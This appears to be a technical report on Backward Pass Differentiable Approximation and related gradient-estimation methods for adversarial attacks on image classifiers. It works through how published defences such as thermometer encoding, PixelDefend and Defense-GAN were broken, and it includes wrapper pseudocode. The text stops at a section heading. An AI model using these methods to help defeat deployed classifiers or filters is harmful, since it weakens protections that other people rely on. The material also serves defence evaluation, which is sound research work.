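# Approximating the backward pass in black-box adversarial attacks

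## What a gradient attack needs and what a black box withholds

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The standard case is an image classifier. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe a network that correctly labels an image as a tiger cat but labels it as a bus after a small, well-chosen change to the pixel values. The weakness is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces demonstrations against linear spam filters back to 2004. Szegedy and colleagues found it in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

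The attacker's budget, written ε (epsilon), limits how much the image can change. It usually applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can change every pixel at once, each by at most ε. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used a budget of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps on a 256-step pixel scale, for most of their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific label that the attacker chose beforehand.

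### Projected gradient descent

Trying random changes within the budget rarely works, so attackers treat the search as an optimisation problem. They choose a loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the model's answer for input x moves away from the true label y, and look for the allowed input with the highest loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues regard the choice of loss as the key component of an attack on a defended model, because a poorly chosen loss can reach its maximum without fooling the model.

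The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a one-step attack that changes every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its derivative. To first order, this raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Each term is tiny, but an image has so many pixels that the sum can be large. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed networks' vulnerability mainly to this near-linear behaviour.

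Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step with a smaller stride and corrects the result each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. For a per-pixel budget the update is

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[x-\epsilon,\; x+\epsilon]}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(x_t, y))\big)$$

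where x is the original image, xₜ the current attempt and α the step size. Take a pixel with value 120 on the 0–255 scale, a budget of 4 and a step of 1. If its derivative stays positive, and the attack starts from the original image, the pixel climbs to 124 in four steps; the fifth would take it to 125, and the clipping puts it back to 124. (Implementations also keep pixels inside the valid range.) Only the sign of each derivative enters the formula, so an attacker with the right signs and the wrong magnitudes takes exactly the same step.

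PGD normally starts from a random point inside the budget, and careful evaluators run it several times. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture is unproven and rests on experiments with the networks they tried, but it helps explain why so many later papers keep PGD and differ over where to get the gradient.

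### The gradient of a pipeline

A deployed classifier is usually part of a larger pipeline. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes this pipeline as an input sensor such as a camera, a preprocessing module such as a filter, and then the classifier. The preprocessing may also be a defence, such as a purifier, which tries to remove adversarial changes before classification. If g is the preprocessor and f is the classifier, the image x becomes z = g(x), the classifier turns z into a vector of class scores s = f(z), and the loss compares s with the true label.

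The derivative of a stage with several inputs and several outputs is its Jacobian, a matrix with one row per output and one column per input. The chain rule combines the stages:

$$\nabla_x L = J_g(x)^{\top}\, J_f(z)^{\top}\, \nabla_s L$$

The computation runs from right to left, starting with the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores. Multiplying this by the transposed Jacobian of f gives the derivative with respect to z, and multiplying that by the transposed Jacobian of g gives the derivative with respect to the image the attacker controls.

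A two-pixel image shows what a single factor contributes. Suppose g replaces both pixels with their average, so every entry of its Jacobian is ½, and the derivative of the loss with respect to z is (3, −1). Multiplying by the transposed Jacobian gives (1, 1), so the attacker should brighten both pixels. Without the Jacobian of g, the attacker would follow the signs of (3, −1) and brighten the first pixel while darkening the second by the same amount, which would leave the average, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

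Each Jacobian must also be evaluated at a particular point. The Jacobian of f must be evaluated at the preprocessed image z, not at x. A backward pass, which carries derivatives from output to input, therefore always follows a forward pass, which computes the output and records the intermediate values.

The attack never needs the matrices themselves. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) counts 268,203 input values for Inception v3, a widely used classifier for the ImageNet photograph collection. A preprocessor that returns an image of the same size would have a Jacobian of roughly 72 billion entries. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation, of which the backpropagation used to train networks is a special case, avoids building it. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains that a programmer can start the backward phase from any chosen vector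 and get the transposed Jacobian times that vector in one pass. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the same calculation as multiplying the stage's outputs by the entries of the chosen vector, adding them up, and differentiating the sum.

According to the survey, one such pass typically takes two to three times as much computation as running the function itself, and always less than six times as much. Computing the full Jacobian of a classifier with 1,000 classes would take 1,000 times as much as one pass. The method needs more memory, however, because the machine has to keep the intermediate values until the backward pass reaches them. Purifiers built on diffusion models clean an image through many rounds of a large network, which takes so much memory that evaluators often skip the exact gradient even though it exists, according to *Sample-Specific Noise Injection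 For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025).

On the backward pass, PGD therefore needs only a rule from each stage that turns a vector with one number per output into a vector with one number per input. The true Jacobian provides one such rule. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) gets another from a differentiable stand-in, while still running the real stage on the forward pass. *advertorch v0.1* (2019), which documents a library of attacks, implements BPDA as a wrapper around a single stage and leaves the rest of the attack unchanged.

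### What carries over to a hidden system

A white-box attack has full access to the system's weights and gradients, but most of its steps don't use the weights. The attacker chooses the loss, the sign step and clipping are arithmetic on the image, and random restarts need only a random number generator. Expectation over transformation (EOT), the usual method for attacking a system that behaves randomly, computes a gradient for each of n runs and averages them, and the averaging doesn't use the weights either. Tramèr and colleagues note that gradients from BPDA or EOT can be used directly in any standard attack, and Ilyas and colleagues write their black-box attack as the ordinary PGD formula with an estimate in place of the gradient.

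If the system returns all its class probabilities, the attacker can compute the first factor in the chain. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the probabilities is −1/p for the true class, where p is the probability the model gave it, and zero for every other class. Only the Jacobian is then missing. *Adversarial Ink* (2023) likewise states that an attacker without access to the inner workings cannot evaluate the Jacobian directly and can only approximate it from inputs and outputs.

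### Grades of access

NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, where the attacker has minimal knowledge and may be able to send queries. A range of gray-box attacks falls between them. These categories are too coarse to show where the missing derivative comes from, so it helps to classify attacks by exactly what the attacker lacks.

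In the mildest case, the attacker knows every stage, but one of them has no usable derivative. For example, the output of a preprocessor that rounds pixel values to a few levels is constant between jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD receives a gradient of zeros. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients "shattered" and introduced BPDA to deal with them. They explicitly assumed a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture, the weights and the defence, but not the random numbers the defence will draw at test time. Under this assumption, they examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, found that seven relied on some kind of unusable gradient, and broke six of those completely and the other partially.

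In another setting, the attacker knows the classifier but not the preprocessor. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* considers this realistic because someone who has compromised the camera can add noise before the filter but not after it. The attacker then lacks the preprocessor's derivative and, if the system does not reveal the preprocessed image z, also the point at which to evaluate the classifier's Jacobian. Using BPDA here extends it beyond its original definition, and general surveys offer little support for the extension. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* holds that its analysis of preprocessing carries over to black-box attacks, but it analyzes only white-box ones. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) say that differentiable approximations of a non-differentiable target are possible, and call the matter an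 open question.

The hidden part can also come at the end of the chain. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) splits the chain into a first part that the attacker knows, with an exact Jacobian, and a hidden remainder, whose gradient the attack estimates from queries. Knowing part of the chain exactly still helps, because the attack then has to estimate only the unknown part.

When the whole model is hidden, it matters how much information its outputs contain. Some systems return a score for every class. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model sealed in a secure hardware enclave on the attacker's own machine, where the attacker can't read the weights but can make unlimited queries. Commercial services more often return only the highest scores. The image-recognition company Clarifai, for example, returned at most 200. Suya and colleagues found only one earlier attack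 designed for this situation.

Other systems return only a label, as when a face-recognition service answers match or no match. Most small changes to the input leave the label unchanged, so the attacker has no slope to follow, and without scores the attacker cannot compute the derivative of the loss with respect to them. Brendel and colleagues argued that this setting deserved more attention because real applications seldom expose scores, and they built an attack that uses only labels. Access to a score does not always help the attacker. When Suya and colleagues adapted a strong score-based attack to a system that reveals only the top score, an existing attack that ignores scores mostly did better, with both limited to 100,000 queries per image.

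In the last case, the attacker cannot query the system before the real attempt. A malware author, for example, may have no copy of the victim's scanner to practise on. The attacker is then limited to a transfer attack, computing the whole adversarial example on a surrogate, a model the attacker does have, and hoping that the example also fools the target.

### Three things "accuracy" can mean

Papers in this area use "accuracy" for quantities that can move independently of one another.

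One is the accuracy of the gradient: how well the vector fed to PGD agrees with the true input gradient. Ilyas and colleagues measure it by the inner product of the two, which is large when they point the same way; a simpler measure is the share of pixels with the correct sign. A poor score here need not ruin an attack. Ilyas and colleagues set a randomly chosen 20% of the signs correctly, filled in the rest by coin toss, and took a single step with a budget of 0.05. More than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images came out misclassified. (The coin tosses are right half the time, so about 60% of the signs were correct in all.)

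Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal, so it depends on the goal as well as the gradient. If a targeted attack is meant to make a classifier label a dog as a teapot, and the classifier labels it as a wolf, the attack has failed even though the classifier is wrong. Athalye and colleagues therefore report both the success rate and the model's remaining accuracy for their targeted attacks on ImageNet.

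That remaining accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, is the measured robust accuracy. It can differ from 100% minus the success rate because the success rate may count only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 images right, and an untargeted attack on those 950 succeeds for 760. The success rate is 760 of 950, or 80%, and the robust accuracy is 190 of 1,000, or 19%.

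Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model. A failed attack may mean that no adversarial example exists within the budget, or only that the search was poor. Brendel and colleagues warned that the two are often extremely hard to tell apart. Tramèr and colleagues later reduced the accuracy of thirteen published defences well below the figures first claimed for them, although nearly all had already been tested against attacks tailored to them. Even when the evaluation contains no mistakes, the result depends on the attacker's access to the model. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against transfer attacks. The weights and budget were the same, so the 18-point difference comes entirely from what the attacker could compute.

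## How the backward pass is replaced

BPDA changes one factor in the chain rule and leaves the rest of the attack alone. Athalye and colleagues define it for a network in which one stage has no derivative, or has one that is no use to an attacker. The attacker picks a differentiable stand-in, written h here, whose output is close to that of the real stage g. One step of the attack then runs as follows:

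1. Run the current image x through the real stage and keep the output, z = g(x).
2. Run the classifier on z and compute the loss.
3. Carry the derivative back from the loss to z, using the classifier's own Jacobian at z.
4. Carry it back from z to x, using the Jacobian of h at x in place of the Jacobian of g.
5. Pass the resulting vector to PGD, which updates the image.

As a formula, with s again standing for the class scores,

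$$\nabla_x L \approx J_h(x)^{\top}\, J_f(z)^{\top}\, \nabla_s L, \qquad z = g(x)$$

The attack uses only the stand-in's Jacobian, and the classifier never receives the stand-in's output. The stage being replaced can also come later in the network. Tramèr and colleagues write the network as a sequence of layers and apply the same replacement to one or more layers that block the derivative.

Athalye and colleagues add that an attacker can also use BPDA on a stage that has a derivative, if a stand-in gives a more useful one. They require only that the two functions be "similar" and set no bound on the difference. With the stand-in, each step points slightly the wrong way, so the attack often needs more steps.

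### The identity approximation

Many preprocessing defences, purifiers among them, return an image close to the one they receive. If g(x) ≈ x, the simplest stand-in is h(x) = x. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, so step 4 disappears:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x))) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z))\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The attacker runs the stage, differentiates the classifier at the stage's output, and applies the resulting gradient to the original image. The attacker needs the stage's output but doesn't need to know how the stage works. According to Tramèr and colleagues, this identity approximation is often effective against layers that try to remove noise from the input.

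Two functions can have nearly equal values and very different derivatives. A stage that rounds pixels to fine levels stays close to the identity everywhere, yet its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Substituting the identity's derivative helps because the exact derivative describes infinitely small changes, while the attacker makes changes of several pixel steps. Over several levels, the rounded value rises at the same average rate as the input, which is the slope of the identity.

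The identity also requires a stage's output to have the same shape as its input, so a stage that turns each pixel into a list of numbers needs a different approximation.

### Origin in the straight-through estimator

The identity approximation comes from neural network training. A neuron with a hard threshold outputs 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Backpropagation through such a neuron therefore gives earlier layers no useful gradient. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) credit Geoffrey Hinton with the idea, from a 2012 online lecture, of backpropagating through the threshold as if it had been the identity function, and they name this the straight-through estimator.

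They also called it "clearly a biased estimator", meaning it differs from the true gradient even when averaged over many random draws. It has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but this is not guaranteed with more hidden layers. It still did well in their one small experiment, which used gating units to switch parts of a network on and off while classifying MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The straight-through network had a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of seven versions, while the version trained with an unbiased estimator had 1.89%.

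Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, trace the idea, which predates its name, to the perceptron, a single-layer network from the 1950s. The perceptron's learning rule amounts to using the derivative of the identity in place of the threshold's. *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* (2022) also traces the idea to the perceptron.

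Accounts differ over what Hinton proposed. *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) derives an estimator that uses a smooth curve's derivative on the backward pass and reports that this matches his original description. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) warns that authors use "straight-through" for both this version and the one that uses the identity. In work on adversarial examples, the term usually means the identity version. BPDA covers both, since a smooth curve is another choice of h.

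A trainer uses the derivative to adjust the network's weights over many examples, while an attacker uses it to adjust one image and leaves the weights unchanged. Yin and colleagues proved that the identity can be a poor choice in training, but that result doesn't directly apply to attacks.

### A rounding stage worked by hand

In this example, an image has two pixels, and a stage rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25. The rounded values are u₁ and u₂, and the loss is u₁² + 2u₁u₂. At x = (0.62, 0.31), the stage outputs (0.5, 0.25), and the loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

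The true gradient is zero, so PGD would not move. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the rounded values are 2u₁ + 2u₂ = 1.5 and 2u₁ = 1.0, and the identity approximation hands these straight back to the pixels. Both are positive, so a sign step of 0.05 raises both pixels. With a budget of 0.1, the attack can take two such steps:

| Steps taken | Image | Stage output | Loss | Identity gradient |
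|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.62, 0.31) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.5 | (1.5, 1.0) |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.36) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.9375 | (2.0, 1.5) |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.41) | (0.75, 0.5) | 1.3125 | (2.5, 1.5) |

The approximate gradient has the right direction but misestimates how much the loss changes. For the first step it predicts a rise of 0.05 × (1.5 + 1.0) = 0.125, while the loss actually rises by 0.4375. The first pixel started just below the jump at 0.625, so changing it by 0.05 changed its output by 0.25. The second pixel also changed by 0.05, but its output didn't change until the next step.

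If the first pixel had started at 0.52, it would have needed three steps to cross the jump, and the first two, to 0.57 and 0.62, would not have changed its rounded value. PGD keeps increasing the pixel because the approximate derivative stays positive even while the output doesn't change. This is one reason BPDA needs more steps. With a budget of 0.1, the pixel would stop at 0.62 and never cross the jump, even with a better gradient.

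Yin and colleagues point out that a vector built this way is generally not the gradient of any function. In the rounding stage, for example, when the second pixel moves from 0.26 to 0.36, the approximate gradient predicts that the loss will rise by 0.10 if the first pixel is at 0.62, but by 0.15 if it is at 0.63, just across the jump. No continuous function can have different slopes along the two sides of the same line. The usual guarantee that a small enough step raises the loss therefore fails, so it helps to record the real loss after every step and keep the best image.

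### Writing the wrapper

In software, BPDA fits into a wrapper around the stage. The wrapper defines two routines, which the differentiation library calls on the forward and backward passes:

```
wrap(stage, standin):

    forward(x):
        save x
        return stage(x)            # real stage, derivatives switched off

    backward(v):                   # v has one number per stage output
        y = standin(saved x)       # derivatives switched on
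        return gradient of sum(v * y) with respect to saved x
```

The last line computes the transposed Jacobian of the stand-in times v. If the stand-in is the identity, the result is v. The output y is used only to compute this derivative.

The wrapper in *advertorch v0.1* accepts either a stand-in function, which the library differentiates, or a ready-made backward rule. The paper's example wraps a defence in one line of code, using the identity function as the stand-in.

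Programmers often get the same effect without a wrapper by using a "stop-gradient" operation, which returns a value unchanged but makes the library treat it as a constant on the backward pass. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) uses it to train on/off masks over a network's weights. In the notation used here, the formula is

$$\text{output} = \mathrm{stop}\big(g(x) - h(x)\big) + h(x)$$

On the forward pass, the two copies of h(x) cancel and leave g(x). On the backward pass, the bracketed term counts as a constant, so only the derivative of h remains.

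*Switchable Activation Networks* (2026) uses a variant that applies the stop-gradient only to h(x) inside the bracket. This works for a hard threshold because the threshold's own derivative is zero. If an attacker used this variant for a stage with a bad but non-zero derivative, the resulting derivative would be the sum of the stage's own and the stand-in's.

### Why the real stage still runs forward

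Athalye and colleagues tried the simpler approach of replacing the stage with its stand-in on both passes and attacking the resulting smooth system with ordinary PGD. It was "completely ineffective" against PixelDefend, a purifier, and many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros.

If the identity replaces the stage on both passes, the attack becomes an ordinary attack on the undefended classifier. Nothing then ensures that the finished image will still fool the classifier after going through the stage, and if the stage is a purifier, it is designed to remove adversarial changes.

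Running the real stage fixes this in two ways. First, the classifier's Jacobian is taken at the image the classifier will receive, so if the purifier has just undone a change, the next gradient is computed from the cleaned image. Second, the attacker measures the real loss. In the rounding example, if the attack instead starts from (0.52, 0.26) and takes one step of 0.05 to (0.57, 0.31), the loss appears to rise from about 0.54 to 0.68 with the identity on both passes. The real stage outputs (0.5, 0.25) before and after the step, so the real loss stays at 0.5.

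### The 2018 case studies

Athalye and colleagues needed BPDA for four of the seven defences in their study that relied on unusable gradients. They beat two others by averaging over random runs. The last defence tried to detect adversarial examples, and they fooled it using images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. Each of these white-box attacks used the kind of perturbation budget for which the defence's designers had claimed robustness. The results are dated, since they concern defences and networks from 2018.

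**Thermometer encoding.** This defence replaces a pixel value with a row of l digits, where digit k is 1 if the value exceeds k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers could not run PGD on such an input, so they built their own attack for discrete codes. The stand-in of Athalye and colleagues was

$$h_k(x) = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$$

For a pixel at 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. Rounding these numbers up recovers the real code. The paper's formula rounds down instead, which would give all zeros. The slope is 1 for the six digits that are on and 0 for the rest, so the pixel's derivative is the sum of the derivatives for those six digits.

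The stand-in only loosely resembles the real encoding, which also suggests why it did so badly when used on both passes. The classifier would have received fractions such as 0.06 after training only on ones and zeros. The stand-in worked well enough when used only on the backward pass. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 per pixel, the designers' attack had left a model with this encoding at 50% accuracy. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0%, and to 1% with about half the budget.

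The designers also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made during training, and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the designers' attack, then reduced it to 30% with BPDA. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept 47% accuracy under the same perturbation limit, so adding the encoding lowered accuracy under attack. They attribute this to training against the designers' weaker attack, which did not teach the network to resist a stronger one.

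*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) proposed several ways of altering an image before classification. The most elaborate, image quilting, replaces each small patch of the image with one picked at random from its nearest matches in a database of patches from clean photographs, so no pixel the attacker changed reaches the classifier. The strongest transformation kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet in the original tests.

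Athalye and colleagues matched the method to each transformation:

- Random cropping and rescaling is differentiable, so EOT was enough.
- For reduced colour depth and JPEG compression, they used BPDA with the identity.
- Quilting, and a method that drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly, are both random and non-differentiable. They combined the two techniques, averaging BPDA gradients over random runs.

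The budget here limited the root-mean-square change across the whole image to 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, rather than limiting the change to each pixel. (The paper's summary table gives 0.005.) On 1,000 ImageNet images with randomly chosen target labels, the attack produced the target label every time, and accuracy fell to 0% even for the strongest defence. In a footnote relevant to black-box attacks, the paper reports that the defence's designers told the researchers quilting might hold up better against an attacker without complete information about the quilting process.

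Rounding colours to a few levels, the simplest of these transformations, later received a closer test. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the identity with a smooth stand-in, a weighted average of all the permitted levels:

$$h(x) = \frac{\sum_t c_t\, e^{-\alpha |x - c_t|}}{\sum_t e^{-\alpha |x - c_t|}}$$

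Here the c's are the levels, and α controls how strongly the nearest level dominates. As α grows, h approaches the real rounding stage. With levels 0.25 apart and α = 10, the slope is about 1.45 at 0.62, which is close to a jump, and about 0.56 at 0.52, which is well inside a level. The stand-in therefore gives more weight to pixels that a small change could move to another level. But its slope is never negative and it treats each pixel separately, so PGD's sign step is the same as with the identity wherever the slope isn't zero.

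Chen and colleagues found that rounding barely helped as a defense on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet but helped substantially on MNIST, where they used only two levels. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. With a budget of 0.3, an attack can raise a pixel from 0.1 only to 0.4, which still rounds to 0. For some images they could prove that no attack within the budget would succeed, so a better gradient would not have helped the attack on those images.

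*PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) purifies images with a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each colour value in an image from the values before it. The purifier works through the image row by row and replaces each value with the one to which the network assigns the highest probability, staying within 16 steps of the original on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. When attacks could change each value by up to 8 steps, the defended classifier kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack in the paper's tables, compared with 0% without the purifier.

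PixelDefend reports an attack on the whole system. The attack treated the purification as one very deep differentiable network and ran PGD through it, but the gradients vanished in the backward pass and the resulting images were identical to the originals. Making 100 of these images took about 10 hours on one graphics card. The paper takes this as evidence that such adversarial examples are hard to find, and its code was published with an invitation to try.

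BPDA avoids the deep network on the backward pass, but the purifier still has to run forward once per step. Song and colleagues report a speed of 3.6 images per second on the same type of card, so purification for a 100-step attack on 100 images would take about 46 minutes. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 9% at the same budget of 0.031, or 8 of 255 pixel levels. They used a different classifier and a newer version of the PixelCNN, so this figure is not exactly comparable with the earlier 46%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

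**Defense-GAN.** The least successful of the four attacks was on *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018), a purifier for MNIST. The defence uses a trained generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image resembling the training data. To classify an image, it searches for the code whose generated image is closest to the input, using many steps of gradient descent from several random starting points. The classifier then receives only the generated image.

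Athalye and colleagues first assumed that the defence's search was perfect and would return the generator's own images unchanged. They looked for adversarial examples among those images and found one every time. These examples failed against the real defence because its imperfect search returned slightly different images. The team then used BPDA with the real search on the forward pass. Accuracy fell to 55%, a success rate of 45%, although one sentence in the paper's appendix gives it as 50%.

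The attack had a generous budget of 0.0051, measured as the overall length of the change divided by the number of pixels. Fooling an undefended classifier took only 0.0019 on average. One plausible reason for the weak result is that Defense-GAN discards any change that the generator can't reproduce. Using the identity function for the backward pass treats every change as if it survived, so part of each step is wasted.

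The remaining 55% turned out to reflect a limit of the earlier attack. An attack in the 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% with the same budget and defence settings. Accuracy fell to 5% with the settings Defense-GAN's designers recommended, which use a much shorter search. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) credits this attack with breaking the defence.

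Jalal and colleagues searched over latent codes, as in the earlier attack on a perfect search, so they had to differentiate only through the generator and the classifier, not through the purifier or a stand-in for it. The real search is imprecise, which had defeated the earlier attack, so they added random noise to each generated image and averaged the loss over 100 draws. The images they found still fooled the classifier after Defense-GAN had shifted them slightly. They could leave the real search out of the forward pass as well because they had a good model of the error it would introduce.

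## When a wrong gradient still points the right way

BPDA supplies PGD with a vector that usually differs from the true gradient, sometimes greatly. The attack can still work because PGD needs only a direction in which the loss rises. How much the loss rises depends on the angle between the two vectors, the step length and how errors accumulate over many steps.

### The gain from one step

Write G for the true gradient of the loss at the current image, and d for the direction of the step, scaled to length 1. If the attacker moves the image a distance η along d, the loss changes by about

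$$L(x+\eta d) - L(x) \;\approx\; \eta\, G\cdot d \;=\; \eta\,\|G\|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between d and G. The distance η is the budget for the step, here measured as overall length rather than per pixel. The gain is therefore the budget times the length of the gradient times the cosine. A direction 60 degrees off the true gradient gains half as much as the gradient itself, and one 84 degrees off gains about a tenth. The loss falls only when the angle exceeds 90 degrees.

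For an image, a cosine of 0.1 between the approximate and true gradients is far better than chance. A random direction in n dimensions typically has a cosine of about ±1/√n with any fixed vector. For the 268,203 input values of Inception v3, that is about ±0.002, so a small step with a cosine of 0.1 increases the loss some fifty times as much as a typical random step of the same length that happens to increase it.

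The formula holds only for short steps, because the gradient changes as the image moves. Suppose it changes by at most K for each unit of distance. Then

$$L(x+\eta d) - L(x) \;\ge\; \eta\,\|G\|\cos\theta - \tfrac{K}{2}\,\eta^2$$

The right-hand side is positive only if η is below 2‖G‖cos θ / K. It is largest when η is half that bound, where the guaranteed gain is ‖G‖²cos²θ / (2K). Halving the cosine halves the longest safe step and cuts the best guaranteed gain to a quarter. An attacker with a poor gradient should therefore take shorter steps and more of them, which fits Athalye and colleagues' remark that BPDA often needs extra iterations.

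### Counting signs

With a per-pixel budget, PGD uses only the sign of each derivative. A single step of size ε gains ε|Gᵢ| at every pixel whose sign is right and loses the same amount at every pixel whose sign is wrong. If a share p of the signs is right, and whether a sign is right has nothing to do with the size of its derivative, the expected gain is

$$\big(p-(1-p)\big)\,\epsilon\sum_i |G_i| \;=\; (2p-1)\,\epsilon\sum_i |G_i|$$

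The sum on the right, times ε, is the largest first-order gain possible from a step of this size. With 60% of the signs right, the attacker gets 20% of that maximum, and with half of them right, the expected gain is zero.

The share of correct signs predicts the gain well only when the derivatives are of similar size or the errors fall on large and small ones alike. If five pixels have derivatives of sizes 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the maximum gain is 10ε. An attacker who gets only the first of the five signs right gains 6ε − 4ε = 2ε, or 20% of the maximum. An attacker who gets the other four right but the first wrong loses 2ε.

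Ilyas and colleagues measured how attack success depends on this share. In the single-step experiment described earlier, they varied the percentage of signs set to their true values, choosing those signs either at random or by largest derivative. The misclassification rate of more than 60% came from setting a random 20% of the signs to their true values and the rest by coin toss.

About 60% of the signs were then correct, so the step achieved about a fifth of the maximum first-order gain. A step with every sign correct would have gained as much with a budget of 0.01 (two to three levels on the 0–255 scale) instead of 0.05. The result therefore depends partly on a large budget and a fragile classifier. With a budget of 4/255 and the same share of correct signs, the step would gain only as much as a fully correct step of less than one level.

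Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, repeated the experiment on ImageNet and extended it to MNIST and CIFAR-10. The perturbation budgets were 0.05 for ImageNet, 0.3 for MNIST and 12 levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, correct signs for the largest 30% of the derivatives were enough to produce a misclassification rate of about 70%.

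They counted only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, which left 792 of 1,000 for ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues describe their figure as a share of 1,000 random images. If they included images that their classifier mislabelled from the start, and it made about as many mistakes, the attack fooled roughly half of the correctly labelled images rather than 60%.

Both experiments used deliberately random errors. A stand-in's errors follow from the structure of the stage it replaces, so they may be concentrated in the largest derivatives or in whole regions of the image.

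### The condition for the identity approximation

Suppose the hidden stage returns an image of the same size as its input, so its Jacobian J is square. Let v be the derivative of the loss with respect to the stage's output. The true gradient is Jᵀv, while an attacker using the identity approximation moves the image along v itself. A small step αv changes the loss by

$$\alpha\,(J^{\top}v)\cdot v \;=\; \alpha\, v^{\top} J v$$

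The step raises the loss to first order when vᵀJv is positive, meaning that moving the input along v also moves the output at least partly along v. This can hold even when J is not close to the identity matrix. For example, a filter that halves the contrast has J = ½I, and the identity approximation still gives exactly the right direction.

Whether an approximate gradient works can depend on the step rule, as in the averaging stage from the start of the report, which replaces both of two pixels with their mean. Every entry of J is ½, and with v = (3, −1) the product vᵀJv is 2, so a step along v raises the loss. The cosine between v and the true gradient, (1, 1), is about 0.45. But PGD steps along the signs of v, (1, −1), and that step leaves the average unchanged. For sign steps the condition becomes (Jᵀv)·sign(v) > 0, and here that product is zero.

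A stage can also fail the condition even when its output looks almost identical to its input. If it shifts the image sideways by one pixel, each derivative belongs to the neighbouring pixel, and vᵀJv becomes the sum of the products of neighbouring entries of v. The sum is positive if neighbouring derivatives mostly share a sign and negative if they mostly alternate. Ilyas and colleagues found that nearby pixels in ImageNet images tend to have similar derivatives, so a small shift is probably harmless for an ImageNet classifier, though a larger one would be riskier.

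For some stages, mathematicians can prove the condition for every v. Wu Fung, Heaton and colleagues (2021), in *JFB*, studied networks that apply the same update again and again until the result stops changing. The exact backward pass through such a network multiplies by the inverse of a large matrix. If each update shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a factor γ, which is less than 1, then the inverse, written M here, satisfies

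$$v^{\top} M v \;\ge\; \frac{1-\gamma}{(1+\gamma)^2}\,\|v\|^2$$

For γ = 0.5 the fraction is about 0.22. It stays positive for every γ below 1, which suggested replacing M with the identity during training.

Wu Fung and colleagues needed more than positivity for their proof, because the backward pass multiplies by another Jacobian between M and the network's weights. That Jacobian can stretch some directions far more than others, which can turn an acute angle into an obtuse one. They therefore added a limit on this uneven stretching, though they found that training worked without enforcing it. An attacker has the same problem if a known stage, such as a resizing step, lies between the image and the hidden stage.

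### Rounding, and a stage that inverts

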